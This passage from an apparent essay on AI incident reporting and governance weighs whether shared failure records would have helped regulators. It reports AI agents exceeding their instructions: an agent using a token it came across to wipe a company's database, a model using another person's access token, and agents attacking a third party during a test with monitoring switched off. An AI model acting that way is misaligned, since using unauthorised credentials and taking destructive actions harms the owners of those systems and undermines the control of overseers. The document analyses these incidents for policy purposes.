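A more serious argument is that there was no shared incident record. Each company fixed its own product and published what it chose, so nobody could count how often agents exceeded their instructions or find the same fault at two vendors. Other industries have such records. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent confidential reports to a NASA-run system since 1976, and car makers must tell regulators about defects. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Chris Parker, a business professor at the University of Virginia, compares AI failures to product recalls,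 where companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators can't see for themselves. If legislators had seen 500 reports of agents using keys they weren't supposed to have, the problem stream would have included a count of such failures as well as individual accounts.

But the bug explanations didn't cause that gap. They were usually the fullest public record of a failure, and without them there would have been even less to count. The gap existed because no law required a record, and when California did write a reporting law, its legislators narrowed it to catastrophes and deception. The companies had some influence on that result, but through lobbying rather than by explaining particular failures. Parker's colleague Timothy Laseter cautions that if every report could lead to punishment or a shutdown, companies might hide their failures. Arnold and Llerena would deal with this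 by keeping basic reports confidential and easy to file, and saving heavier duties for the worst incidents.

The last argument is that people learned more slowly because they treated each failure as a closed case. Two months before Opus 4.6 wiped PocketOS's database with a token it had come across, Anthropic had reported the same model using another person's access token. Anyone who connected the two incidents would have had reason to ask, before July, what an agent with stronger hacking skills would do with a credential it found. A regulator who asked this in May might have required real-time monitoring of tests, which OpenAI had switched off for the test that went wrong.

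That sequence is easier to see in hindsight. The models came from different companies, and an agent using a key it found to finish a chore is very different from 700 agents attacking a third party. No US regulator had the power in May 2026 to order monitoring of OpenAI's internal tests. The public repairs at Railway are unlikely to have reassured OpenAI's engineers, who had much better evidence of their own. Treating the 5 July compromise as a repaired fault did delay learning, but it misled people at OpenAI rather than regulators.
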